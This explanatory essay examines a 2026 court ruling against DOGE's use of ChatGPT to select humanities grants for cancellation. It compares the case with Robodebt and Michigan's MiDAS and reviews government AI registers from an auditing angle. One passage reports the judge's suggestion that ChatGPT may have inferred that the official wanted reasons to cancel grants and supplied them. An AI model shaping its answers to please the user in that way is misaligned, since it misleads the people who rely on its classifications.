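In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit, had used ChatGPT to select many of the grants for cancellation. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, and declared all the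 cancellations unlawful.

### How two officials chose the grants

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium or low connection to DEI and related subjects, or none. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then met NEH's leaders on March 12. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

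Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH's staff had rated as unconnected to DEI. He submitted 1,162 short descriptions, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer in less than 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and then gave a brief explanation. The fullest version of the prompt, which is in the plaintiffs' brief, American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

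Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications or look at the projects' websites. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for all of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced officials, which affected waste management |
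| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | The work celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| An edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873 | The event significantly affected Black civil rights |

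McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them, but nobody tested this. The wording of the question could explain many of the answers by itself, because almost any humanities project relates to culture or to understanding other people, though ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". An auditor could separate the two explanations by rerunning the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a more neutral question.

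ChatGPT also treated similar projects differently. It answered "Yes" for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and "No" for a program for veterans and others in West Texas to read literature about war. McMahon concluded that the difference was the veterans' race. The projects also differed in other ways, unlike the paired cases a researcher would use, but ChatGPT's explanation for its "Yes" specifically mentioned recognizing Chinese American veterans.

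### A fixed format for a vague question

The prompt asked for a strict format, but ChatGPT did not always follow it. Its answer on plastics is about 177 characters long and contains the forbidden phrase "this description". Its answer on West Texas contains "this initiative". However, Fox may have used more than one version of the prompt.

Ordinary software could easily have enforced the 120-character limit, but that would not have improved the answer about plastics. The problems came from the question and from what Fox did with the answers. The format also left ChatGPT little room to express doubt. A project with a slight connection to DEI got the same "Yes" as one designed to promote it.

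Fox combined the grants that ChatGPT had flagged with those that NEH staff had given any rating from low to high. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, the resulting spreadsheet listed 1,057 grants, all marked "Yes" for DEI. Its "DEI Rationale" column contained either ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word, or a note that NEH had identified the connection. The spreadsheet therefore didn't distinguish grants that NEH officials had rated low risk from those they had rated high.

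The two men then turned to the roughly 400 remaining grants from the Biden administration. Cavanaugh testified that they treated these as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. The final list had 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 survived.

It is hard to tell from these numbers what ChatGPT's answers changed. A grant marked "Yes" could not be kept. But if 1,057 of the 1,477 cancelled grants were on the DEI list, about 420 were cancelled without that label, and only 40 of the roughly 460 unlabelled grants (about 9%) were kept. Changing ChatGPT's answer from "Yes" to "No" would therefore usually have left a grant cancelled, though on a different ground. Someone who tested only for changes in the final result could conclude that the DEI label hardly mattered, even though it was the reason the officials acted on.

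### Three sets of reasons

The grant holders received nearly identical letters instead of ChatGPT's explanations. In the letters, DOGE wrote that the government was redirecting the money to further the president's agenda. One version also accused the recipient of breaking the terms of the grant, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had done so.

The letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, but Fox sent them from an email address outside the agency's normal system. McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature and had not known about ChatGPT. On April 1, he had urged Fox to spare grants whose rationale made clear that they had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

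An auditor who wanted the real reasons would therefore have had to examine the letters, the explanations in the spreadsheet, and whatever led ChatGPT to its answers. The lawsuit uncovered the spreadsheet explanations, which were enough to show that the letters were misleading without anyone needing to know what had happened inside the model.

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete official record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, keyword searches or DOGE's part in the process. After Judge McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more documents, which described all three. The plaintiffs could then question Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald about them under oath.

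The American Council of Learned Societies (2026) provides some of this evidence in spreadsheets that the court released on March 6, 2026, eleven months after the cancellations. One contains the staff's ratings, and another contains DOGE's review of grants for DEI. Outsiders can check each classification because the prompt, the descriptions and the answers were saved together. An exact replay would also require the model version and settings, and McMahon's opinion refers to the tool only as ChatGPT. But a replay would have added little in this case, since the saved answers already showed what the officials had relied on.

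### Who reviewed ChatGPT's answers?

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that a person made the decision afterward. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read an explanation, disagreed with it and left the grant in place.

This test is useful for other agencies too. Officials who really review a model's output would normally reject some of it, and an agency that keeps both the output and the decisions can find those cases. A lack of rejections could also mean that the output was good, but McDonald quickly identified several explanations that did not support the label, even though he saw only some of them during his testimony. A reviewer with the same knowledge and the power to remove grants from the list would probably have rejected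 many.

Fox defended some of ChatGPT's answers when lawyers asked him about them. He agreed, for example, that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it focused on a single race. This weakened the government's position because it showed that an official had endorsed race as a reason to cancel a grant.

The government also argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She held that when a government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they count as the government's own under the Constitution. Under this reasoning, an agency can't shift responsibility for a biased output to its supplier, even if nobody at the agency intended the bias.

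### What the ruling decided

McMahon did not rule that agencies may not use ChatGPT, or that its answers were too inaccurate to rely on. The cancellations were unlawful for three other reasons:

- They violated the First Amendment, because the government had punished grant holders for views it associated with DEI, and for their perceived association with the previous administration.
- They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the government had used characteristics such as race, religion and sex to select grants.
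- Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH's grants.

None of these depends on a language model. If Fox had read all 1,162 descriptions himself and applied the same test, the cancellations would still have been unlawful. A perfectly accurate model would not have made them lawful, because the test itself was forbidden. McMahon said "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct" when she allowed the grant holders to sue as a group.

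The ruling is therefore weak authority on how accurate or stable a government's model has to be. McMahon did not decide the case under the Administrative Procedure Act, where such questions would more naturally come up. The case is much stronger as evidence about auditing. It shows that a government can run a uniform process, keep a reason for every item and still be unable to justify the result, and that an official record can leave out the model entirely.

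McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds, but she did not order it to pay the money immediately. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities (2026)* reports that NEH has begun to restore the grants.

The day after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal, according to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026). The American Council of Learned Societies and its fellow plaintiffs are separately appealing McMahon's earlier dismissal of their claims about closed offices and programs. That appeal, scheduled for argument on May 29, 2026, does not challenge the ruling on the grants.

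### Robodebt: a fixed rule without a legal basis

Fixed rules might not have prevented the harm in the NEH case. Two of the best-known failures of automated government involved programs that applied a fixed calculation to everyone.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayment of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on how much a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. If the person did not supply payslips or other details, the scheme divided the total evenly across the year and compared the average with what the person had reported.

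Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 two-week periods, her income is A$500 per period. The program would count A$500 as unreported income in each of the 13 periods when she was on benefits, and would calculate a debt.

The arithmetic is correct and gives the same result on every run. The error was to treat an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, which the law required the government to establish. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt calculated this way. In 2021, the judge approving a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

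Warnings had come much earlier. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be consistent with the law, according to the 2023 report of a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. From late 2016, people who had received demands complained publicly, and journalists reported their cases. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Instead of appealing, the government dropped the debts in those cases and kept using averages for everyone else.

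An auditor could have found the flaw by testing the case of one made-up claimant, but a readable rule helps only if someone independent can see it and has the power to stop its use.

### Michigan: a fraud finding by default

Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar mistake and added an accusation of fraud. From October 2013, it compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with the earnings claimants reported for each week on unemployment benefit. It often spread the quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who had worked for the first half of a quarter and then claimed benefits could appear to have unreported earnings.

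The system then sent the person a short questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud by default. Many never saw the questions because the agency had posted them to online accounts they had stopped using after their benefits ended. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus repayment and interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

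MiDAS therefore made a factual error, because an average does not show what someone earned in a given week, and a legal error, because silence does not prove an intent to deceive. When the state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement, it reversed 93% of them. The system accused about 40,000 people in total, including those in cases where officials had played some part.

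The problem came to light because claimants went to lawyers, including a university law clinic that noticed the same pattern in case after case. Journalists reported on it, and a group of claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015. The state stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. In 2022, it agreed to pay $20 million to settle another case, after Michigan's highest court ruled that people could claim damages for due process violations.

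The two systems would have done well on a test of repeatability, because each would normally have returned the same result for the same records. They also treated people with the same records alike. But they lacked a lawful rule and a reliable way for people to correct the facts before the government took their money.

Fixed rules made the harm easier to repair. Once the Australian government had conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on averages and refund them together. The same can be true when a language model is involved. In the NEH case, McMahon allowed the grant holders to sue as one class because the government had used a common process and criteria. If a model instead denied each benefit claim for different reasons, and those reasons varied between runs, claimants might find it much harder to show that they shared a complaint.

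### What public registers disclose

Several governments publish information about their AI systems without waiting for a lawsuit, because most people affected by a government system can't order an agency to produce 3,700 documents.

The UK has the most detailed format of the three described here. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, a public body completes a record for each tool that either significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. The record covers the tool's purpose, its data, the role of officials, the risks, and how people can appeal. The government made these records mandatory for central departments in February 2024.

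The UK government's official collection of algorithmic transparency records held 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after they became mandatory, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The number has grown since, but outsiders can't easily tell how many are missing, because the government may withhold some records and has no complete public list of tools to compare them with. When the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched its own register in 2023, it listed more than 40 automated tools, many of them found through freedom of information requests. The official collection had only a handful at the time.

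Australia requires less detail. Since 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement, which describes in general terms why the agency uses AI, in what kinds of work, and how it monitors the results. One statement covers the whole agency, so it does not have to name any particular system. A revised policy that took effect in December 2025 adds a register of individual uses, but the register is internal.

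The Australian statements can also be hard to find. In 2025, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, Alexandra Sinclair and Kimberlee Weatherall looked for them at 224 agencies. They easily found only 29, and a deeper search brought the total to 101, or 45%. The other 55% did not necessarily break the rules, since the policy only recommends a statement for some of those agencies.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies when it first appeared, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate entries in earlier inventories at 15 of 20 agencies. Some entries lacked required information, and others described things that were not AI. The office later counted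 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before, so inventories can go out of date quickly.

The table shows whether each format requires the information an auditor would need most.

| Format | What one entry covers | Model version | Prompts | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency record | One tool | The template has a field for it | No separate field | A field for performance, but the public body chooses the measure |
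| Australian transparency statement | A whole agency | Not required | Not required | Not required, beyond a general account of monitoring |
| US inventory for 2024 | One use of AI | Not required | Not required | Not required, though agencies answer questions about testing for uses that affect rights or safety |

An agency can report more than the format requires, but it can also fill in a field with very little. "Performance" in a UK record could mean the share of correct answers, the time saved, or staff satisfaction. None of the three formats has a field for how often a model gives different conclusions on repeated runs, or how often officials reject its output.

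Even complete registers might have missed the use of ChatGPT at NEH. The process lasted about three weeks, while the US inventories are annual. Fox also worked for another part of the government and used a general product that anyone can open in a browser. If NEH had listed it, an entry such as "a chatbot helps staff classify grants" would have been accurate but raised no concern. The prompt would have revealed far more, because it asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI without defining the term.

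Agencies have some good reasons not to publish every prompt. A prompt for detecting fraud could show people how to avoid detection, and a supplier may regard its instructions as a trade secret. Those reasons do not apply to an auditor or a court that can keep the prompt confidential. They are also weak reasons for withholding from the public a prompt used to decide who qualifies for a benefit, since a prompt that states the legal test should contain little that the public isn't already entitled to know.

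Freedom of information requests can fill some of the gaps. They produced the figures on failed checks of asylum interview summaries in the UK. In 2024, the Public Law Project used freedom of information law to obtain an internal assessment of a system for detecting fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The assessment found statistically significant differences between groups in whom the system selected for investigation. But requesters have to suspect that a system exists, and agencies can withhold details.

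### Which failures outsiders get to see

Court cases can't show how often government systems fail. NEH, Robodebt and Michigan became known because each harmed many people in the same way within a short time. The NEH plaintiffs also included national associations of scholars and writers, which had experienced lawyers. A model that wrongly denied one benefit claim in fifty, for a different reason each time, might never produce a pattern that a law clinic or journalist would notice.

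The selection can also make automation look worse than it is. People rarely sue over systems that work, and a settlement often ends a case before a judge has examined the evidence. The agencies that keep the best records may look the worst, because their records give lawyers more evidence. If Fox had used ChatGPT without saving its answers, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to show how he had classified the grants.

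Registers have a different bias, because agencies write the entries about themselves. A missing entry could mean that an agency does not use AI, that an exemption applies, or that nobody filled in the form. An independent body could distinguish these explanations by choosing agencies at random, checking their contracts and software, and comparing its findings with what they have published. It could also examine closed cases, including those in which nobody complained.

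Even a perfect federal inventory would do little to help the worker who quit over unpaid overtime, because it does not cover her state's unemployment office. She would have the letter, her own file, and a right to appeal. The letter may not mention a language model, just as the NEH letters did not mention ChatGPT, so her lawyer should ask early whether anyone used one and request the prompt and the unedited output before the agency deletes them.
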